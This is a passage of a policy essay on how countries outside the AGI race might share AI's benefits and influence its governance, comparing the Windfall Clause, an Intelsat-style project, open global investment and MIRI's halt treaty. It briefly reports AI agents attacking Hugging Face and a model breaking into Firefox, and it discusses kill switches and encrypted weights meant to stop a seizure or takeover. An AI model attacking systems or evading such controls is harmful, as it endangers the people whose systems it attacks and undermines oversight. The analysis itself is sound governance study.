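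Collecting the money could be much harder than getting a company to sign the Windfall Clause. In a 2020 critique, posted as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike warns that a company making $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape its obligation. He overstates the sum, since the company would owe less than $2 trillion under the 2019 brackets and would have no reason to spend more than it owed, but that would still be enough to fund a huge legal fight.

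*England & Wales & Windfalls*, an analysis of English law, concludes that the clause is unlikely to run into trouble over directors' duties or because the company gets nothing in exchange for its promise. It recommends that drafters state the clause's purpose and require good faith, so that a court could recognise deliberate evasion. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* says a judge might be more willing to make a company hand over promised shares than to enforce other versions of the clause, particularly if the shares counted as unique. The company might also sell its technology to a buyer who paid for it in good faith, and that buyer might owe nothing.

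If the American government took over the project or banned payments abroad, a court could not easily help other countries. The Windfall Clause is therefore useful if a company tries to back out of its commitment, but it offers little protection against the company's own government.

### What has become of the companies' pledges

OpenAI's 2018 charter lists broadly distributed benefits as its first principle. When the company began raising private money in 2019, it capped investors' returns, with a limit of 100 times their investment for the earliest ones. Any returns above the cap would go to the non-profit that controlled the company.

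OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The foundation may get more than it would have under the cap if OpenAI is moderately successful, but it will probably get far less if OpenAI comes to earn a large fraction of world output, which is when other countries would most need the money. The foundation has said it will initially spend $25 billion, or about $3 for each person in the world, on health and on protection from AI's risks. It will decide how to spend the money, and no foreign government has a right to any of it.

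Dennis and colleagues found in January 2025 that no other company in the AI supply chain had a structure requiring it to distribute profits above a set level. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their personal wealth. The pledge could do a great deal of good, but they can choose the recipients, and it doesn't bind the company's other shareholders.

### What a country could receive instead of cash

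Dennis and colleagues divide benefit-sharing into sharing financial proceeds, access to AI systems, and the resources to develop them. For a country that does not trust those racing to build AGI, who can take a benefit back matters as much as which kind it receives.

| Form | Who can withdraw it | What risk it spreads | Does it build independence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | The payer can stop future payments | Very little | Only if the country invests it well |
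| Cheap access to models | The developer or its government, immediately | Misuse, though the developer can block users | No, and it may increase dependence |
| Computing capacity | Whoever owns or operates the data centre | Training of dangerous models | Yes, if the country controls the centre and has engineers |
| Technology transfer, including open weights | Nobody, after delivery | Misuse and a closer race | More than any other form |
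| Shares | The company's home government can freeze them | Very little | They bring income and some votes, but no technical skill |

Once a country has a technology, it no longer needs the supplier, which makes the technology both hard to take back and dangerous to share. Cash paid in advance avoids this problem, because the country can keep it and it doesn't directly help anyone build a weapon.

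At the start of 2025, a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere it was sold, which was at least a fifth of average income in the poorest countries. Companies could charge less there, although customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price. OpenAI did not offer the service in seven countries, including Iran and Venezuela, so companies can already cut off a country. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an international body that would buy or develop AI systems for people whom the market serves badly. A developer would find it harder to cut off a body that bought for a hundred countries than to cut off a single country.

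Oxford University researchers found in 2025 that only 32 countries hosted data centres specialised for AI. Epoch estimated the same year that, of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked, the United States had about 75% and China 15%. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises another census, which divides the world into a "Compute North" that can develop AI, a "Compute South" that can mainly run it, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity.

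A country can host a data centre without controlling it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) reviewed 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and estimated that American companies operated 48% of them, weighted by investment. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the companies that run or have announced cloud centres in Indonesia, Singapore, India and South Korea. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) points out that export controls and sanctions can cut off such capacity from outside the country.

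Owning chips helps, but a country also needs reliable electricity, cooling and people who can use them. Only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. By one count, only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022. Many countries would gain more at first from power lines, internet cables and jobs for their own engineers than from a data center.

A public fund could buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends to people around the world. Its income would rise with the companies' profits, partly offsetting the disruption they caused. Few poor countries could afford to do this alone. At Anthropic's current value, 0.1% of the company would cost $1.2 billion, about what Kenya's national government spends on health in a year. The shares could also be frozen in a conflict. When Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's foreign reserves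 in 2022, they did so for reasons many people support, but every other government saw that it could be done.

### What governments are asking for

African leaders who met in Kigali in April 2025 proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund that would draw on public, private and charitable money. They want computing, training and data that Africans control.

At the New Delhi summit, India promoted a voluntary charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI, meaning wider access to the basic resources for building it. India has also tried to widen access at home by renting out more than 38,000 AI chips to researchers and start-ups for about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour.

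In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China says that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, opposes technological monopolies, and calls for developing countries to have a bigger voice. Many governments agree, but the proposal also serves China, which is the main target of American chip controls. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) observe in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that the rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences how AI's benefits spread. A poor country can sometimes use this rivalry to get better offers from both sides, but either side can withdraw its offer when it no longer needs the country as an ally.

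The EU is rich enough to want its own supply of AI computing power. In 2025 it announced plans to raise €20 billion for up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips.

All four plans are mainly about gaining the ability to build and use AI. None includes a demand for a fixed percentage of the profits from AGI, perhaps because few governments yet expect those profits to be enormous. If AGI is close, leaving this out is a mistake, because a percentage is much easier to win before anyone knows what it is worth.

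The United Nations has made the most modest request. Its advisory body on AI recommended a global fund in 2024, and in February 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres set a target of $3 billion for building basic AI capacity in developing countries. He noted that this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. It comes to less than 50 cents per person in those countries. A single frontier training run could cost $1 billion by 2027, according to an estimate that Dennis and colleagues cite. The UN fund could pay for useful skills training and shared computers, but it would do little to reduce anyone's dependence on the leading developers.

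### Why income might not reassure anyone

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh distinguish between the claim to benefit from technology and the right to help govern it. A country could receive free medicine and a generous income from a foreign AGI project and still have no way to object when the project's owner demanded a military base or a change of government. Depending on the income would make it harder to refuse.

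Donors already try to use money in this way. In December 2017, Trump threatened to cut aid to countries that supported a UN resolution against his recognition of Jerusalem as Israel's capital. The resolution still passed with 128 votes. But those countries could manage without the aid, and they might not be able to manage without an AI system that ran their hospitals and tax offices.

Dennis and colleagues count "sharing governance" as a benefit in its own right. They cite a UN finding that 118 countries took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives, while the G7 countries took part in all of them. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a consortium that would give countries otherwise left out of the race some influence over AGI development as well as a share of the results.

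The Global Environment Facility, an international fund, counts both countries and contributions when it votes. If its council can't reach consensus, a decision needs the support of 60% of the member countries and of donors who gave 60% of the money. If two racers paid for most of an AGI project with this rule, neither they nor the other countries could decide anything alone. One vote per country would let small states outvote the countries that paid for the project, and votes based only on money would let the racers decide everything.

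The International Monetary Fund requires 85% of votes for its most important decisions, so the United States, with about 16.5%, can veto them. Under the same rule, non-racing countries could together veto decisions about AI if they held 20% of the votes between them. The veto should cover only a few decisions that would be hard to reverse, such as training a much more capable system, changing whom the system obeys, using it against another country, or ending the payments. A broader veto could cause deadlock, as it has in climate negotiations, where almost any member can block almost anything.

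**Guarantees of sovereignty.** In 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders when it gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. The promise gave Ukraine little beyond a right to complain to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. A similar promise from the owner of a superintelligence would offer even less protection, because no other country could help the victim.

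If all the data centres are in one country, its government could ignore other countries' votes and vetoes. Bostrom and colleagues suggest two ways to ensure that the future includes at least a little generosity. A very powerful actor could be generous, or many actors with different values could each keep some influence. Countries that fear domination should prefer the second, because it doesn't depend on the character of whoever wins.

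An agreement also has to be worded so that it still works after enormous change. *Stable Agreements* gives the example of someone who rents a neon sign just before wartime restrictions on lighting at night make it useless, though the contract remains in force. A promise to share a company's profits could likewise remain in force but pay nothing if the government nationalised the company and stopped reporting profits. Drafters could instead tie the payment to world output and state that it continues regardless of who owns the project.

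Countries outside the race should also ask for something they can receive before anyone launches AGI and keep at home. AI that finds and repairs weaknesses in their computer networks is a good candidate. It would make these countries harder to coerce, and the racers would benefit too, since attacks spread across borders. The United States already gives China data on objects in orbit so that their satellites don't collide, even though the two countries trust each other very little. Defensive AI would be harder to share safely, because a system that can find a weakness can also exploit it. A supplier might therefore deliver the repairs and keep the model.

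## Which proposed arrangements come closest to being acceptable?

Several people have drafted arrangements that would give countries outside the race some of the safety, openness, benefits and influence they want. Most would have AGI built by one government, a company with foreign shareholders, or a group of countries. Another would stop everyone from building superintelligence. None provides everything those countries want, and if AGI is close, any of them would have to be working within a few years to help.

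### A national project

The American government could take over AGI development, as it did with the atomic bomb. It would not have to negotiate with other countries, and it could move fast, as the Manhattan Project did when it produced a bomb in about three years. By pooling American companies' chips and researchers, it might also extend the country's lead over China and use the extra time for precautions. But China would then have more reason to race or to sabotage the project.

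Other countries would depend on American goodwill. Bostrom recalls that Congress cut Britain off from atomic research in 1946 despite a written promise that full cooperation would continue unless both countries agreed to end it. A country that had contributed nothing to an American AGI project could expect even less goodwill.

A national project would also remove a safeguard. Bostrom points out that when a company builds AGI under government regulation, either the company or the government can refuse to release a dangerous system, but in a national project only the government can.

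### CERN and the United Nations

Some people would prefer a shared laboratory like CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva. CERN's member states fund it, and each has one vote on its council, however much it pays. That would suit smaller countries well. But CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. An AGI laboratory would have to keep its most valuable results secret, and the system it built would have military uses whatever its members intended.

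Bostrom doubts that a laboratory with staff from all over the world, some perhaps with diplomatic protection, could keep those secrets. The laboratory would also be expensive. CERN spends a little over a billion Swiss francs a year, while MacAskill expects the largest AI training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Competing projects would also continue unless governments banned them separately, and an agreement to do that would already solve most of the problem.

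A project led by the United Nations would have the best claim to represent everyone. Forethought thinks it would be more likely than a coalition of democracies to include China, but less feasible and more vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council. No international organisation runs a leading AI project today, so the racers would have to hand their advantage to a body in which other countries could outvote them. The failure of the Baruch Plan suggests that agreeing on terms would be hard. When the United States shared an important technology in the 1960s, it deliberately kept the UN out of the talks.

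### How Intelsat shared satellites

In May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first man into space, President Kennedy called for a worldwide system of communications satellites. The United States had the technology to build one alone, and the telephone company AT&T wanted to. But AT&T would probably have served the rich countries, where most of the calls were, and American officials wanted to win over the poorer ones. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the joint venture the officials set up instead.

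Congress created a private company, COMSAT, in August 1962. Two years later, the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim terms for Intelsat, an international organisation that would own communications satellites while COMSAT managed them. Members invested money, received a return and paid for the service they used. They also got free access to the technical information.

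Each country's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. They counted very long-distance domestic calls, such as those between Hawaii and the mainland, which increased the American share to about 60%. The terms guaranteed that this share would never fall below 50.5%. On 14 kinds of important decision, however, the United States needed another 12.5% of the votes, so it had to win over at least some of the Europeans. For certain decisions, the additional requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock, which Canada, Japan and Australia could supply together. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

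Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969. Negotiations on a permanent agreement began that year, and it took effect in February 1973. The agreement capped the American vote at 40%, however much the country used the system. COMSAT lost its role as manager over the next few years. Every member state got one vote in a new assembly, although a board with weighted membership ran the organisation from day to day.

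The permanent agreement also made it easier for members to set up separate systems, and by the 1990s Intelsat was competing with regional satellites and fibre-optic cables. Governments privatised it in 2001. Rich countries no longer needed it, and the United States no longer had a Soviet rival to beat. Poorer countries had more to lose, because Intelsat had to charge every country the same prices, so competition in rich countries had lowered prices in poor ones too.

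Intelsat is good evidence that a country with a large technological lead may share ownership and votes without being forced to. But the circumstances made sharing more attractive. A communications satellite is of little use unless other countries build ground stations, and the American government wanted the goodwill of poor countries more than the profits. Everyone also expected the American lead to shrink, so the government was willing to give up influence later in return for control at the start.

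Forethought acknowledges that the United States might refuse this trade if it expected its lead in AGI to grow. This seems to me the analogy's most serious weakness, because the promise to renegotiate was valuable only while the other members were getting stronger. If AGI made the host country dominant, the others would negotiate the permanent terms from their weakest position yet.

### MacAskill's version for AGI

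Writing for Forethought in January 2026, MacAskill adapted Intelsat's terms to an international AGI project. It would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. He admits that this is unjust to most of the world but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control. Taiwan would not be a founder, which he hopes would make it easier for China to join.

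The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that had not secretly trained large models or attacked a member. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals.

Members would hire one or more AI companies to build AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than those companies would otherwise attempt. They would ban anyone outside the project from training above 10<sup>27</sup> operations without its approval. The larger runs would bring AGI sooner, which MacAskill accepts in exchange for a lead big enough to let the project stop at dangerous moments. In the race model, a large lead does allow this, but a coalition that gained its lead by accelerating would have less time to learn how to use it.

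**The two-thirds rule.** Votes would be allocated by equity, so the United States could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions would include what values the AI should follow, when to deploy it, which countries are in good standing and how to amend the treaty. These would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). The four founders from the chip supply chain could therefore block a major decision by voting together.

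The rest of the world could not outvote a united group of founders. The founders would hold 67% of the equity, just over two-thirds, so other countries would have only 33% even if they bought every share on sale and all voted the same way.

Companies could own shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23% and their shares weren't counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%. That would give it a two-thirds majority by itself, and only the rule about founders would restrain it. MacAskill's summary of the plan includes that rule, but his draft treaty text leaves it out.

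**India's share.** Half of the 10% reserve would be split equally between countries and half according to population. If all 193 UN members qualified, India would receive

*5%/193 + 5% × (1.48 billion / 8.3 billion) = 0.03% + 0.89% = about 0.9%*

The board would have a seat for each country with more than 1% of the investment in the project. If every UN member qualified for the reserve, India's free share would be too small for a seat, even if it counted as an investment, which it probably wouldn't. No country has more people than India, so no other country could earn a seat from the reserve either. If China lost its good standing, India's share would rise to about 1.1%, which could give India an awkward incentive to favor excluding China.

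India could buy a seat on the board. If the project raised $1 trillion, a 1% stake would cost $10 billion. India could afford that, but it is close to Malawi's entire annual GDP.

The split also favours tiny countries. If the project's profits reached 20% of today's world output, the reserve would pay about $145 a year for each Indian and $245 for each Kenyan, but around $600,000 for each of Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 people. Negotiators could easily fix this by putting more of the reserve into the part allocated by population.

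The payments would be harder to guarantee. Countries in good standing would also get cheap access to some models and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. But the members would decide who was in good standing and could amend the treaty by the same vote, so the nine founders could withdraw all of these benefits.

The project would split its computing power equally between data centres in the United States and data centres in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches in case the American government tried to seize the project. The project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that at least six of the nine would have to cooperate to reassemble them.

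MacAskill suspects that Washington would reject the kill switches, and suggests a weaker version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. Encryption has limits too, because a computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it, and whoever controls that computer may be able to copy the model. These measures would make a takeover slower and more obvious, which could be very valuable, but they would not make it impossible.

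The other difficulty is China, which could join only as a minor shareholder and would have to stop its own frontier training. As long as China expects to catch up, the plan probably fails the participation condition for the rival that matters most. MacAskill has become more hesitant about an international project since he wrote the plan, partly because he now thinks companies may solve the problem of controlling AI for commercial reasons.

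### Open global investment

Under Bostrom's "open global investment" model, companies would develop AGI, the host government would regulate them, and people and governments worldwide could buy their shares. The model could involve one AGI company or several. He presents it as better than the present system and quicker to arrange than a new organisation. Much of it already exists. Anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares in Google's parent company, and Anthropic has issued a prospectus for its listing.

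A company could issue different classes of share. In Bostrom's illustration, each share earns the same profit, but a class A share has one vote, a class B share has 10 and a class C share has 1,000. Anyone could buy class A. Classes B and C might be reserved for citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI, with some class C shares going to founders.

This gives governments a reason to accept the framework, but it could leave most shareholders powerless. If a company had 999 million class A shares and one million class C shares, the class C owners would receive 0.1% of the profits but have just over half the votes.

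Bostrom wants even rival powers to invest, perhaps with a cap of 20% for any one country. A 20% stake in Anthropic would be worth about $240 billion at the company's current value. He hopes that Chinese investors who stood to gain from an American company's success would be less eager to sabotage it, though he concedes that this wouldn't be enough to make China abandon its own projects. American officials who review foreign investments can already block a significant minority stake, and they would probably block a Chinese stake that large.

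**Protection against seizure.** The model depends on foreign owners trusting the United States not to take the company. Bostrom suggests public promises, laws against special taxes or nationalisation, and putting data centres and intellectual property abroad. He also describes a cryptographic safeguard. Twelve countries might each hold a key that sends a regular signal to the data centres, which would run only while at least five signals arrived. Any eight countries, but no fewer, could then shut them down. Trump opposes American companies building data centres abroad, which would rule out the simplest of these protections.

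In a later version of the paper, Bostrom argues that American law protects foreign shareholders better than a treaty would. Congress can override a treaty with an ordinary statute, and foreigners then have no remedy in American courts. But the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, and foreign owners can sue for it. He gives the example of the Sioux, whose 1868 treaty guaranteed them the Black Hills. The army seized the land after prospectors found gold, and the Supreme Court awarded compensation only in 1980.

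This is a strong argument against relying on treaties alone. The Sioux did eventually win $100 million, but they have refused it because they want the land. A foreign government that lost its shares in an AGI company might likewise find money a poor substitute for influence, especially if the money arrived after a long court case. Washington could also freeze the shares without taking ownership of them.

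Bostrom says his model would spread AGI's gains more evenly than an American national project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. If Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's people, owned a national project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership.

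The first figure follows from his assumptions, and the second is an informed guess. It starts from the Gini coefficient of 0.89 for the world's wealth and is slightly higher because rich people own an even larger share of the stock market than of other wealth. The wealth data count only adults, and doing the same for the national project would lower its figure to about 0.95, so the difference between the two figures is small.

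This gap could also easily disappear. Bostrom assumes that the national project would give foreigners nothing. If the American government divided 5% of the gains equally among everyone in the world, the coefficient would fall to 0.95 × 0.96, or 0.91, the middle of his range for open investment. If it shared 10%, the coefficient would fall to 0.86. Private owners could share their gains too, and Bostrom expects taxes to spread some of them, so the comparison depends as much on what the owners give away as on who they are.

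The coefficient also leaves out most of what matters to a poor country. A farmer in Malawi with no savings would own nothing under either arrangement. Bostrom replies that charities, religious organisations and governments could buy shares for people too poor to invest. But nothing in the model requires or pays them to do so. Votes could also be far more concentrated than profits, because of the share classes and because people who invest through large funds usually let the fund managers vote.

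**Criticisms and replies.** Algon (2025), in *Open Global Investment*, an article from an AI safety website, sorts the criticisms into three groups.

Some critics say the model won't work, because China restricts foreign investment and even the United States might break its promises. Bostrom answers that these problems make the model less likely to happen but no less desirable, and that strong demand for American bonds shows investors still trust the country. The bond evidence is fairly weak, because the American government needs people to keep buying its bonds but might not need foreign investors once it had AGI.

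Others say the model does too little about misuse or an AI that escapes control. Bostrom thinks governments could add safety rules to it, and notes that both the company and the host government could stop a dangerous release. He agrees that it doesn't suit people who want to halt AGI completely. His reply is fair, but it means the model's safety would depend almost entirely on rules he leaves others to write.

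The last complaint, from the programmer Wei Dai, is that the model rewards founders and early investors for increasing the risk of extinction. Dai says he turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion. Bostrom is reluctant to punish people afterwards for following the existing rules, and prefers moral criticism. He would accept higher taxes, such as an extra 10% on gains above $1 trillion, as long as they stopped well short of confiscation. Such a tax could help people abroad only if the host government chose to send them some of the money.

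### A treaty to halt work on superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research group, thinks none of these projects should go ahead yet. In November 2025 it published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building such an AI, possibly for decades.

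Nobody knows how much computing power would produce such a system, so the authors set low limits.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations | No approval needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Approval, monitoring and approved methods only |
| More than 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Banned |
| More than 10<sup>23</sup> operations of further training on an existing model | Banned |

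The ban would start at 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is less than a tenth of the computation used to train GPT-4 in 2022 and a thousandth of MacAskill's limit. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s working at 40% of capacity would need about five years to reach the main limit, so a small cluster that escaped inspection could not easily break it.

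Better methods would weaken these rules. The paper cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train would take 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, and nobody would need approval to train it. The treaty therefore also bans research that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

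**Checking compliance.** MIRI's *Summary* (2026) would require both American and Chinese inspectors to approve each monitored run on site. Either government could request inspections at short notice and would keep using its own spies and satellites. To enforce the research ban, officials would interview scientists and protect whistleblowers. MIRI thinks this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The research ban would still be the hardest part to enforce, since a few people testing an idea on a small computer leave far less evidence than a data centre.

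**Keeping the benefits of AI.** Under the draft treaty, people could keep using models trained before it, and developers could build specialised systems for purposes such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars. Only countries that joined could operate large clusters of AI chips, which would be a reason to join. The draft has no fund for poorer countries, but it would not charge them either, because Executive Council members would pay the running costs.

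This bargain was designed for models that are safe to keep using. According to the paper, if somebody trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, governments would also have to control its use, which would need more invasive measures. Some of those measures may already be necessary after a year in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and a downloadable Chinese model broke into Firefox.

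**Enforcement.** The coalition could respond to a violation with sanctions. As a last resort, its members could use cyberattacks or military force against a site where somebody was developing superintelligence, even in a country that had never signed the treaty. A strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country might start the kind of war that the treaty is partly meant to prevent. The proposal's defence is that frightened governments might attack anyway, and that agreed procedures would make this less likely. That is plausible if the rules require good evidence, but the members judging the evidence would include those that wanted to strike.

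The Executive Council would initially consist of the United States and China, and would act only when both agreed. If either broke the treaty, it could block the Council from confirming the violation, though the other could still respond on its own. Countries such as India or Kenya might attend some discussions by invitation, but they would have no vote on limits that applied to them or on the use of force.

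**Lost gains.** The authors accept that a halt would delay useful AI, give up the American lead and hurt the industry. They think even a 10% chance of extinction justifies this. The delay could also cost lives, as in Bostrom's surgery comparison. The draft suggests conditions for ending the halt, such as years of success on the control problem, but lifting it would need American and Chinese consent, so either country could prolong it for reasons unrelated to safety. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but would have to let the others make sure that it had no means of building superintelligence.

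*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in conference proceedings in July 2026, still said that the political will for such a treaty did not exist. MIRI proposes working toward one in stages, beginning with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, followed by secure channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September is a small part of this. The later stages would probably take much longer. START I took nine years of intermittent negotiation, even though both sides already knew how to count the missiles it covered.

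### The proposals against the tests

For a country outside the race, the halt treaty does the most for safety, and MacAskill's project offers the best combination of benefits and influence. I would not call either acceptable as written. The halt treaty would need to give non-racing countries votes and create a fund to help them use existing AI. MacAskill's project would need to protect the reserve from the people who make payments to it. It could give the reserve votes and raise the threshold for major decisions to 85%, as at the International Monetary Fund. Countries outside the nine founders could then block a major decision once they had bought a little over 5% of the equity. Cutting off payments to the reserve should count as a major decision.

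Open global investment is the easiest arrangement to start, and a government that buys shares now can still press for a treaty. Buying shares is a sensible hedge for Singapore or Norway, but offers little to a country with nothing to invest.

In the table, E marks an answer that is based mainly on evidence, meaning a historical record, existing data or a proposal's written terms. J marks a judgement about how something untested would work.

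| Proposal | Safety | Openness to outsiders | Benefits for non-racing countries | Their influence | Feasible within a few years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project | Mixed: more control, but a fiercer race (J) | Poor: the Manhattan Project was secret (E) | Whatever the host chooses to give (J) | Almost none: even Britain lost its place (E) | Yes, if the host government wants it (J) |
| Open global investment | Depends on separate regulation (E) | Limited: mainly company accounts (E) | Mostly for people with savings (E) | Small, and share classes could reduce it (E) | Yes: much of it already exists (E) |
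| Intelsat-type project (MacAskill) | Good if it wins a long lead, poor if China races (J) | Good for founders, unclear for others (J) | A tenth of the equity, which founders can withdraw (E) | Some for founders, no veto for others (E) | Doubtful: Intelsat took two years, but AGI is harder to share (J) |
| CERN-type laboratory | Weak unless governments also ban rivals (J) | Less than at CERN, because of secrecy (J) | Good for members (J) | One vote each, if it copies CERN (E) | Unlikely (J) |
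| UN-led project | Good only if the racers join and stop their own work (J) | Wide, with a high risk of leaks (J) | Potentially the widest (J) | The strongest, apart from Security Council vetoes (J) | Very unlikely (J) |
| Halt treaty (MIRI) | The strongest, if countries obey it (J) | Extensive inspection, controlled by two countries (E) | Existing and specialised AI, but no fund (E) | No vote on the Executive Council at first (E) | Unlikely without a large change in political will (J) |
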